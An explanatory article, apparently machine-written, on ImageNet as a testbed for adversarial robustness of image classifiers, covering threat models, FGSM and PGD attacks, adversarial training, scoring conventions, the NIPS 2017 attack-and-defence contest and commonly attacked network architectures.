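# ImageNet as a testbed for adversarial robustness

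## What are ImageNet and an adversarial example?

ImageNet is a database of more than 14 million photographs, each labeled with the name of an object in it. Computer scientists built it to train and test image classifiers, which are programs that assign pictures to categories. A yearly contest on part of it, which ran from 2010 to 2017, became the standard measure of progress in image recognition. Researchers later began altering the photographs' pixels slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, and counting how often a classifier that labeled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer under such changes.

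### The dataset and its contest

ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a lexical database that groups English synonyms into sets ("synsets") and arranges them in a hierarchy, where "whippet" falls under "dog" and "dog" under "mammal". *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), written by the contest's organisers, reports 14,197,122 images across 21,841 synsets. To fill a category, the ImageNet team typed its synonyms into image search engines in several languages. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each picture showed the object. Harder categories needed more votes, so a picture of a Burmese cat might need five people, while a picture for the general category "cat" needed far fewer.

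The contest used only 1,000 categories, or classes. The organisers picked them so that no class sits above another in the hierarchy, so "dog" and "whippet" cannot both be on the list. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, which brought the number of breeds to 120, and they have not changed the list since. This 2012 version, also known as ImageNet-1K, is what robustness researchers normally mean by "ImageNet". It has 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so researchers who don't use the contest's server score their models on the validation images. Attack experiments also use the validation images, often only a sample of them. For example, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) drew 1,000 at random for *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*.

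Every contest photograph has exactly one correct label, even if it shows a dog on a sofa next to a lamp. The contest therefore scored programs by top-5 accuracy, which counts a program as correct if any of its five guesses matches the label. Top-1 accuracy counts only the first guess. *Models and pre-trained weights*, the catalogue of ready-made networks for the software library PyTorch, lists a common network, ResNet-50, at 76.1% top-1 and 92.9% top-5. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won, and to 2.25% in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Robustness scores are normally top-1, so they are not directly comparable with those contest results.

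ImageNet photographs come in many sizes, but most networks take images of one fixed size. The usual method, documented by PyTorch, shrinks the picture until its shorter side is 256 pixels and then crops the central 224 × 224 square, though some networks take other sizes. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. In most experiments the attacker changes these numbers directly, though papers often don't state this assumption.

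### What a network computes

The classifiers that won the contest from 2012 on are convolutional neural networks. Such a network passes the image through a stack of layers containing small filters, which are grids of numbers a few pixels wide. The computer lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each number in the filter by the pixel value beneath it, adds the products, and slides the filter to the next position. A simple non-linear function then adjusts the sums. The adjusted sums form a new grid, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls an activation map, and this grid becomes the input of the next layer. Because the same filter passes over every position, it can respond to an edge or an ear anywhere in the image. The last layer produces 1,000 scores, one per class. A formula turns them into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction.

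The numbers in the filters are the network's weights, and training sets them. A loss function compares the network's output with the true label and gives a single number, which is small when the right class gets a high probability. The gradient of the loss contains a slope for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly and everything else stayed the same. Training repeatedly nudges every weight against its slope, using one batch of images at a time. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the layers. It can also compute slopes for the 150,528 input numbers, with the weights held fixed. This gradient shows in which direction each input number should move to make the network's answer worse. Most attacks with full access to a network use this calculation.

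Researchers rarely need to train an ImageNet network themselves. A trained network's weights are a file of numbers (25.6 million for ResNet-50), and anyone, including an attacker, can download the file and run the classifier with a few lines of code. The same network name can refer to different weights. PyTorch offers two sets for ResNet-50, one with 76.1% top-1 accuracy and the other with 80.9%.

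### The rules of an attack

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes adversarial examples under evasion attacks, in which the attacker leaves the trained model alone and alters what goes into it. The exact definition varies. Write x for the source image, x′ for the altered one, f for the classifier and c for the true class. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, distinguish three versions:

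- the prediction changes: f(x′) ≠ f(x);
- the prediction is wrong for the altered image: f(x′) ≠ c(x′);
- the prediction differs from the true class of the source image: f(x′) ≠ c(x).

These nearly coincide if the classifier is accurate and the change is too small to alter what the picture shows. The accuracy condition is hard to meet on ImageNet. A network with 76% top-1 accuracy misclassifies about one in four clean photographs, and researchers have to decide what to do with those photographs.

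A robustness evaluation needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, a claim that covers attackers who may replace the whole image is false, because they can always succeed.

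The rule about what the attacker may change is normally a limit on the size of the perturbation δ = x′ − x. Two measures of size dominate:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

Under the L∞ norm, only the largest change counts, so a limit of ε lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε at once. The L2 norm is straight-line distance and limits the total change. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and programs divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1, so a budget of 4/255 means four steps on the original scale. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, uses this budget for ImageNet, and Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) adopt it for their attacks in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. Dong and colleagues list several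 older ImageNet defences designed for a larger budget of 16/255.

The choice of norm changes which alterations count as small. If an attacker moves all 150,528 values by the full 4/255, the L∞ size of the change is 0.016 and the L2 size is about 6.1. If the attacker instead moves a single colour value from 0 to 255, the L2 size is only 1, but the L∞ size is also 1, about 64 times the limit of 4/255. Both norms are stand-ins for the idea that the picture should still show the same thing, and neither measures what a person would notice. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model highly limited, but they defend it because it is precise and because a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers.

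An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack must make the model predict one particular wrong class, which Dong and colleagues chose at random for each image in their experiments. ImageNet's classes include 120 dog breeds, so an untargeted attack can succeed by getting one terrier breed classified as another, while a targeted attack may have to get the terrier classified as a teapot.

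Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the network under attack, called the victim model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the victim, including its weights, and can compute gradients on it. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the victim's outputs, which may be probabilities or just the top class, or has no access at all. An attacker without access can still build adversarial examples on a surrogate, a different network they have access to, such as a downloaded one, and hope that the examples also fool the victim. The tendency of adversarial examples to fool models other than the one they were built on is called transferability. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, put the share that transfers at anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data. NIST counts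 transfer attacks as black-box, whereas Fenaux and colleagues treat them as a separate kind.

Few real attackers have white-box access to a company's model. Researchers still test with it because a defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge should also survive one with less, whereas surviving a less informed attacker doesn't show that a defence would survive a fully informed one. Cryptographers assume the enemy knows the cipher for the same reason.

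### FGSM and PGD

The simplest gradient attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the weights, y for the true label, L for the loss and ∇ₓ L for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss.

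Goodfellow and colleagues use a weighted sum to explain how such tiny changes can add up to a large effect. If the input has n values and the weights have an average magnitude of m, changing every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε · m · n. The shift grows with n, even though no single value changes by more than ε. With the 150,528 inputs of an ImageNet picture, an illustrative magnitude of 0.01 for every weight, and ε = 4/255, the sum shifts by about 23.6. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift it by only around 0.06, because most of the changes would cancel out. In their ImageNet demonstration, a perturbation of 0.007 per value, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, changed the answer of the network GoogLeNet.

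A real network is not a weighted sum, though, and we don't yet know whether this account is the whole explanation. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same photographs to four sizes, trained networks on each size, and found that attacks on larger pictures needed a smaller average change per pixel. They don't settle whether the cause is the geometry of large inputs or the design of the networks.

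FGSM treats the loss as if it rose in a straight line all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, one step reads:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. For the L∞ norm, this means clipping each value separately. The table shows one step for four invented pixel values on the 0-to-255 scale, with a budget of 4 and a step size of 2. The attack has already taken some steps, so the current values differ from the source.

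| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source image | 120 | 64 | 200 | 254 |
| Permitted range | 116 to 124 | 60 to 68 | 196 to 204 | 250 to 255 |
| Current value | 123 | 61 | 201 | 254 |
| Gradient | +0.03 | −0.20 | −0.01 | +0.07 |
| After the step of 2 | 125 | 59 | 199 | 256 |
| After clipping | 124 | 60 | 199 | 255 |

Pixel 2's slope is twenty times as steep as pixel 3's, but both pixels move by 2 because only the sign of the slope matters. Pixels 1 and 2 exceed the budget by 1, so they are reset to its limit. Pixel 4 is still within 4 of its source value, but it stops at 255 because 256 is not a valid colour value. Pixel 3 had risen to 201 and now moves back down because the slope at the current picture has the opposite sign, a correction FGSM cannot make.

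PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget rather than from the source image. Without the random start, it is the older basic iterative method, and Kurakin and colleagues fairly complain that the name PGD obscures this. To make either version targeted, the attacker replaces the true label with the desired class and takes steps that lower the loss for that class.

To test how close PGD comes to the worst possible perturbation, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of ten images. The final loss values lay close together, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their images came from MNIST and CIFAR-10, two datasets of very small pictures, so the evidence for ImageNet is indirect. The conjecture also doesn't rule out that PGD may fail where another kind of attack succeeds. This can happen when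 a defence makes the gradients useless without removing the errors, a fault known as gradient masking.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The same mathematics describes the best-known defence. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small after an attacker has done their worst within the budget:

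min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training. In practice, the programmer runs PGD on each batch of images against the current weights, then trains the network on the perturbed images with their correct labels. Each update changes the network, so the attack has to start afresh on the next batch. With ten PGD steps, each batch needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one, which is a lot of computation over 1.28 million photographs.

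If training computed the inner maximum exactly and the resulting loss were small for every image, no permitted perturbation could fool the network on those images. PGD only approximates the maximum, so adversarial training does not prove that a network is robust. Researchers have to measure its robustness by attacking it.

### Keeping score

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. *RobustBlack* (2024) points out that, strictly, an image should count as robust only if no permitted perturbation changes the prediction. An attack tests only some of these perturbations, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound that a stronger attack can lower. Much of the field therefore reports results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

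The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the classifier gets wrong. It would equal 100% minus the robust accuracy if everyone divided by the same number of images. For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues count only images that the classifier got right beforehand, because an attacker deserves no credit for an error that was already there.

In a hypothetical example, two classifiers label the same ten photographs. Classifier A gets eight right before the attack and two after it. Classifier B gets five right before and two after. The photographs each classifier got wrong before the attack stay wrong.

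| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 8/10 = 80% | 5/10 = 50% |
| Robust accuracy | 2/10 = 20% | 2/10 = 20% |
| Attack success rate, initial errors left out | 6/8 = 75% | 3/5 = 60% |
| Attack success rate, all ten images | 8/10 = 80% | 8/10 = 80% |

When the initial errors are left out, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues relate the three measures as follows: robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate). The two classifiers then have the same robust accuracy, since A scores 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 and B scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. B looks more robust by attack success rate, though it gets no more photographs right under attack and far fewer without one. *RobustBlack* prefers the success rate because it separates resistance to attack from ordinary accuracy. That is a fair reason, but the success rate can make a poor classifier look good, so it should be reported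 with clean accuracy.

Some papers include the initial errors in the attack success rate. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides by all test images, so its rate gives the same information as robust accuracy. For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues also divide by all images, but count only those classified as the attacker's chosen class. If three of A's ten photographs meet that condition, the targeted success rate is 30%, while robust accuracy may be 20% because the other five errors went to different classes.

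Dong and colleagues plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget, ε, for 16 models and found that one defence could be more accurate than another at a small budget but less accurate at a larger one.

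## How did ImageNet become the common ground for attack and defence research?

The attacks and measures described so far work on any set of labelled pictures, and in the field's first years researchers took most of their measurements on two sets much smaller than ImageNet. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels each. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, 32 × 32 pixels each. Researchers began using ImageNet because its contest had produced the best-known networks, and at first they used it mainly as a source of striking pictures.

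### AlexNet and the ostriches

Nobody entered a deep learning model (a neural network with many layers) in the contest's first two years, and the best error rate was 25.8%, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). AlexNet, the only such entry in 2012, beat the runner-up by about ten percentage points, and by 2014 nearly all entrants used deep networks. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, later wrote that mainstream computer vision had largely abandoned convolutional networks until the 2012 contest.

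The contest also influenced how people trained networks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces the adoption of two standard training techniques, dropout and batch normalisation, to the gains they brought on ImageNet. Anyone who wanted to show that the best neural networks had a serious flaw therefore had an obvious network to test.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did so a year after AlexNet's win, and gave adversarial examples their name. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, had helped to build AlexNet. They looked for the smallest perturbation r that makes a network f give a chosen wrong label l to the image x:

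minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

This version has no budget. PGD fixes the size of the change and looks for the most damage within it, whereas Szegedy and colleagues fixed the damage and looked for the smallest change. Finding the exact minimum is too hard for a real network, so they minimised a sum instead:

c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term grows with the perturbation, and the second shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the wrong label. The constant c balances the two, and the researchers searched for a value that gave the altered image the label l without unnecessary distortion. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method that is slow here.

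In "Intriguing properties of neural networks", Szegedy et al. attacked AlexNet on ImageNet and published a random selection of altered photographs, all of which it classified as "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, compared with 0.058 to 0.14 for their MNIST networks.

Szegedy and colleagues did not measure distortion on ImageNet and MNIST by the same criterion, so these figures do not establish that ImageNet pictures are roughly 9 to 21 times easier to attack. Each MNIST figure is the average distortion needed to reduce a network's accuracy on its whole training set to 0%, while the ImageNet figure is an average over 64 pictures. The MNIST models were also different, being linear classifiers and small networks without convolutions. The 0.14 figure comes from a linear classifier whose weights were so tightly restrained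 that it got 20% of the test digits wrong. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues drew a safer conclusion from the work, that on some datasets, such as ImageNet, the eye could not tell the altered image from the original.

Szegedy and colleagues also examined how such a small change could alter AlexNet's answer. For each layer, they computed an upper bound on how much the L2 size of a change can grow as it passes through. The bounds ranged from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and the product of all eight is about 790,000. A large upper bound doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, though a small enough one would have ruled them out. For their systematic tests, such as how often examples made for one network fool another, they went back to MNIST.

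### Borrowed networks

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) said in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that they chose AlexNet because it was widely known and a trained copy was publicly available with the software package Caffe. That copy had a top-1 error of 42.6%, against 40.7% for the original, but they thought the difference was unlikely to affect their results.

Nguyen and colleagues started from random noise rather than a source image, so their pictures were not adversarial examples in the usual sense. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters a picture at random and keeps the new version if the network assigns it to some class with more confidence than any earlier picture. On MNIST, fewer than 50 generations produced static that the network labeled as a digit with 99.99% confidence. They suspected that this happened because a network can overfit a training set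 as small as MNIST's 60,000 images, so they tested the idea on ImageNet's 1.3 million.

The larger dataset made the network somewhat harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although noise-like images for 45 classes still reached 99% or more. Nguyen and colleagues then switched to a method that favours regular patterns, such as stripes and repeated shapes, and the median rose to 88.11% in a quarter as many generations. Cats and dogs were the hardest classes to fake. The researchers suggested two explanations but didn't settle which was right. The network may have overfitted these animals less because it was trained on more pictures of them, or a picture that looked like one breed may also have looked like others, which divided the network's confidence among them.

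The fast gradient sign method greatly reduced the computation needed for an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to fool GoogLeNet with an altered photograph of a panda. This single demonstration became a standard illustration of the subject, but their error rates came from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST they allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.25, a quarter of the full range from black to white. They justified this budget by arguing that each pixel of a digit is essentially ink or no ink, so people can still read the digit afterwards. The same change to a photograph would be visible. A budget therefore means little without the dataset it belongs to, which is one reason to want a common dataset.

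### From single pictures to 50,000

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked a trained Inception v3 network on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They limited the change to each pixel value, with limits ranging from 2 to 128 on the 0-to-255 scale. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) halved top-1 accuracy even at the smallest limits. Accuracy then changed little up to a limit of about 32 and fell towards zero beyond that, but by 128 people could no longer recognise the images either. Attacks that took many small steps reduced accuracy more, with finer changes to the images.

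Two of their decisions suited ImageNet in particular. They added an attack that aims for the class the network considers least likely, so that a dog might be classified as an airplane rather than as a similar breed of dog. They also limited their further experiments to budgets of 16 or less, because people see such a change as slight noise, if they see it at all. They reported no test of this limit with human viewers. The 2017 contest, which the same three researchers helped to organise, used the same limit, as did work published in 2026.

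They then printed clean and altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a handheld phone in ordinary indoor light, and ran the cropped photographs through the network. The table gives top-1 accuracy at a budget of 16. Each row uses a separate random sample of 102 images, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Attack | Clean images, photographed | Altered images, as files | Altered images, photographed |
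|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Basic iterative method | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Least-likely class | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

FGSM, the weakest attack when applied directly to image files, was just as effective after the images were printed and photographed. The least-likely-class attack, which had cut the network's accuracy to 1%, lost most of its effect. Kurakin and colleagues think the iterative attacks depend on subtle patterns that a printer and camera destroy. In a separate test, blurring, added noise and JPEG compression had a similar effect, undoing as many as 80 to 90% of the iterative examples. The researchers also showed some of the prints, including a picture of a washing machine, to a phone app that ran a different network, and the app misclassified them too.

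*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reported that printing destroyed the perturbations of ordinary FGSM and PGD on six ImageNet photographs, at budgets from 2 to 16, and that the network classified the prints correctly. When the attacker computed the loss from the network's predictions on the photographed print, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. Six photographs are too few to estimate a general rate, but the results suggest that FGSM perturbations may have survived printing in 2016 partly because of the particular printer, camera and network.

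### The trouble with MNIST

Most researchers were still testing their defences on small images. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting and rejecting adversarial examples and bypassed all of them. They tested the methods on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that success on MNIST's digits often did not carry over to CIFAR-10's colour images.

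Two of the detectors were neural networks trained to tell altered images from clean ones. On MNIST, they caught at least 98% of adversarial examples made without taking the detector into account. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% meant also rejecting 40% of clean images, though their inventors had made no claims about CIFAR-10. Kernel density estimation, which checks whether a network's internal activations for an image resemble those for training images in the same class, was the best of the ten on MNIST but completely ineffective on CIFAR-10.

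One method instead worked better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. It uses dropout, running the network repeatedly with random units switched off, and flags an image if the answers vary too much. Against an attacker who didn't know about it, it caught 75% of the adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. An attacker who did know about it succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this took about five times as much distortion as before, which was still too little to see. So small datasets don't always make a defence look stronger than it is, but a result on one of them is a poor guide to results on another.

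Carlini and Wagner advised researchers never to rely on MNIST alone, but wrote that CIFAR was a reasonable test for the time being and that harder datasets such as ImageNet might become necessary as defences improved. Within months, Liao, Liang and colleagues cited this warning in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) and complained that only adversarial training had been thoroughly tested on ImageNet and that some methods that worked on small images might not work on large ones. For example, earlier researchers had tried to clean up MNIST digits with a denoising autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it without the noise. When Liao and colleagues built a convolutional version for ImageNet, it blocked some attacks but cut accuracy on clean photographs from 76.7% to 58.3%, because the compression lost fine detail.

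### The NIPS 2017 contest

By then the research group Google Brain had organised a public contest using ImageNet's classes as part of NIPS 2017, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. In their report on the contest, Kurakin and colleagues explain that people who invent a defence also choose the attacks they test it on, and may miss the one that breaks it. In a contest, independent teams build the attacks and have a strong incentive to make them work.

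The organisers required a task that was hard enough to be interesting and well known enough that teams could reuse existing classifiers instead of building new ones. They also required new images, so that nobody could have tuned a program to them. ImageNet met the first two requirements, but its photographs were already public. The organisers therefore collected pictures that had never appeared in a public dataset, labeled them with a trained ImageNet classifier, and checked the labels by hand. They gave teams 1,000 of these ImageNet-compatible images for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final round.

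These photographs are much easier for a network than ImageNet's own. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) report in *CAAD 2018* that Inception v3 misclassified only 3.1% of the 1,000 released images, whereas Liao and colleagues found that it misclassified 23.3% of a sample of ImageNet validation images. The likely cause is the labelling procedure, which would favour pictures that a classifier already recognised if the organisers mostly discarded the ones it got wrong. This is useful for attack research because the attack causes almost every error that remains, so it hardly matters how initial errors are counted. However, success rates on these images are not directly comparable with those on ordinary validation images.

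Teams could enter an untargeted attack, a targeted attack or a defence. They submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. An attacking program had 500 seconds to process each batch of 100 images and was given a limit on how much it could change each pixel value. The organisers drew this limit at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255, and clipped any change that exceeded it. The attackers could not query the defences, so they had to rely on surrogate models.

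A defence's score was its average accuracy over all attacks and images:

score(d) = (1 / (|A| · N)) · Σ over attacks a · Σ over images k of [ d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ ]

Here A is the set of attacks that ran without failing, N is the number of images, Iₖ is an image and yₖ is its true label. The bracket equals 1 if the defence d classifies the altered image correctly and 0 otherwise. The organisers scored attacks similarly, by the share of defence-image pairs on which they fooled the defence. The winning defence's raw total of 691,044 points and score of 0.953 imply that it faced 145 attacks on each of the 5,000 images.

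After the contest, the organisers also calculated a worst-case score for each program, which did not affect the ranking. This score was a defence's accuracy against the most effective attack on it, or an attack's success rate against the defence that best resisted it.

| Track | Entries | Winner's average | Winner's worst case | Best worst case of any entry | Best baseline's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
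| Defence | 107 | 95.3% | 11.8% | 53.6% | 77.3% |
| Untargeted attack | 91 | 78.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% | 34.6% |
| Targeted attack | 65 | 40.2% | 0% | 0% | 20.0% |

The average rewarded defences for withstanding many attacks, including weak ones, but a real attacker would choose the strongest available. At least one attack reduced the winning defence to 11.8% accuracy, while the defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, finished 24th. The official ranking is therefore a better measure of how a defence fares against typical attacks entered in 2017 than of its security.

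TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. Its attack, which Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) describe in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, carries part of each step's direction into the next and attacks several networks at once. In the untargeted track, the team built its examples on eight networks. In the targeted track, its examples did not transfer at all, so the team attacked several commonly used networks and relied on other teams having built their defences on them. Many teams had done so, because training a robust ImageNet classifier from scratch took too much computing power and a few trained ones were free to download. Although the rules described a black-box attack, the attackers often had the weights of the network they were attacking.

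The winning defence places a denoising network in front of the classifier. Liao and colleagues first trained a denoiser to match each altered image to its original, pixel by pixel. It removed most of the perturbation, but the classifier's layers amplified what was left. At a perturbation budget of 16, accuracy was only 13.8%, no better than without a defence. They then trained the denoiser so that the cleaned image would produce the same activations in the classifier's upper layers as the original. Accuracy rose to 67.4%, even though the cleaned images contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones. These tests assumed an attacker who knew the classifier but not the denoiser. For the contest, the team trained a separate denoiser for each of four downloaded networks and averaged the networks' outputs.

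### A test set that stayed

The rules required teams to publish their code, so the next contest could start from the winning programs. CAAD 2018 kept almost the same format but doubled the maximum budget to 32 and gave attackers much less time per image. Sharma and colleagues won both attack tracks. For the untargeted track, they used a network trained in advance to produce a perturbation in a single pass, then doubled the perturbation's size to fill the new budget. On the 1,000 images released in 2017, this attack fooled the 2017 winning defence every time, while a shortened version of the 2017 winning attack fooled it 69.9% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the defence, because its makers had trained it for a budget of 16 and both attacks had included two of its four networks among their surrogates. By then, other researchers had also broken the denoiser with white-box attacks.

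Researchers kept using the 1,000 images after both contests ended. In February 2026, Wang, Ge and colleagues compared more than a hundred transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and ran their experiments on this set, which they call widely used. They shrank the images from 299 × 299 to 224 × 224 pixels and allowed perturbations of up to 16/255, the top of the 2017 range. Many of the methods they tested build on the 2017 momentum attack, and the winning denoiser is one of their five defences.

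The organisers had collected new photographs to keep teams from tuning their programs to familiar ones. More than eight years of public use have removed that safeguard, and the 5,000 images the organisers kept secret are not part of the set Wang and colleagues describe. The set is also small. With 1,000 images, chance alone can shift a success rate near 50% by about three percentage points in either direction, although comparing two attacks on the same images removes some of this uncertainty.

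### Convenience and threat

People gave mostly practical reasons for choosing ImageNet. Trained networks were free to download, which mattered to Nguyen and colleagues in 2014 and to the contest organisers in 2017. The task was hard enough that a defence suited only to tiny pictures would fail. Results were comparable because Russakovsky and colleagues had left the data unchanged from 2012 and everyone could use the same photographs, labels and networks. These are good reasons for choosing a shared test, but they don't show whether anyone would want to carry out the attacks.

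According to *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020), earlier research on attacking machine learning dealt mainly with programs that perform a security task, such as filtering spam or detecting malware. Such a program has an opponent by definition, and each error in the opponent's favour is a security failure. After 2013 most researchers moved to general image recognition, where it is much less obvious who gains if a network mistakes a washing machine for something else. The paper cites the doubts of Gilmer and colleagues on this point and discusses altered stop signs, which are meant to fool self-driving cars. People can see the alterations, and someone who wanted to cause a crash could more easily cover or remove the sign.

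The contest organisers had in mind a spammer who might upload an image with a perturbation that gets it past a social network's filter. The spammer would control every pixel, so the case fits the contest's rules fairly well, except that a spammer has no obvious need to keep each pixel within 16 steps of its value in an original photograph. The organisers also expected that similar weaknesses could one day let someone take control of much more powerful AI systems. Serban and colleagues see a second reason to study adversarial examples, because they expose a lack of robustness that could keep networks out of some uses even if nobody attacks them. For that purpose the perturbations should resemble what a system will meet in operation, and in 2020 Serban and colleagues still considered the choice of distance measure an open question.

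## Which networks are attacked, and does the choice change the result?

Researchers mostly attack a short list of ImageNet contest entrants and their successors. When the attacker has full access to the network, the choice hardly affects whether the attack succeeds. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 ImageNet networks, and their stronger white-box attacks fooled almost all of them nearly 100% of the time. Even one step of FGSM can be enough. Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, used it with ε = 1 and cut top-1 accuracy from 54.6% to 4.4% for AlexNet, from 68.2% to 8.6% for VGG-16 and from 66.3% to 4.4% for ResNet-18. The choice matters much more in transfer attacks, where the same examples can fool one network four times as often as another.

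### The usual victims

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. Its first two layers use large filters, 11 × 11 and 5 × 5. VGG-16 and VGG-19, from 2014, follow the same plan with 16 and 19 layers, but all their filters are 3 × 3. Three such layers in a row cover a 7 × 7 patch of the image with 27 weights, instead of the 49 in a single 7 × 7 filter, and apply the non-linear function three times instead of once.

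GoogLeNet, also called Inception v1, runs filters of several sizes (1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5) side by side on the same input and stacks their outputs, so the next layer receives fine and coarse detail together. Inception v3 is a deeper version that takes 299 × 299 pixel images, so an attacker can change 268,203 input values instead of the usual 150,528.

Very deep networks used to be hard to train because the gradient shrinks on its way back through the layers. ResNet solves this with skip connections, which add a block's input x to its output F(x), so that the block passes on x + F(x). The gradient can then travel back along the plain x without passing through F. DenseNet takes this further by feeding each layer the outputs of all earlier layers in the same block. Su and colleagues list these figures for some of the networks they tested:

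| Network | Year | Layers | Weights | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 8 | 60 million | 56.9% |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 16 | 138 million | 71.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 22 | 6.7 million | 69.8% |
| Inception v3 | 2015 | 48 | 23.9 million | 78.0% |
| ResNet-152, second version | 2016 | 152 | 60.6 million | 77.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2017 | 121 | 8.2 million | 74.9% |

The vision transformer (ViT), introduced in 2020, divides an image into patches instead of sliding filters over it. A 224 × 224 image typically becomes 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, each converted into a list of numbers. In every layer, a calculation called attention scores how relevant the patches are to each other and uses the scores to update each patch with a weighted average of the patches. Opposite corners of the image can therefore influence each other from the first layer, whereas an early convolutional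 filter covers only a few neighbouring pixels. Swin, a transformer from 2021, starts with smaller patches and computes attention only within small windows. It shifts the windows between layers so that information can cross their borders, and merges neighbouring patches in deeper layers. ConvNeXt, from 2022, is a convolutional network without attention, but it borrows several features from transformers, including a first layer that cuts the image into patches. The adversarially trained versions of Swin and ConvNeXt are among the most robust ImageNet classifiers.

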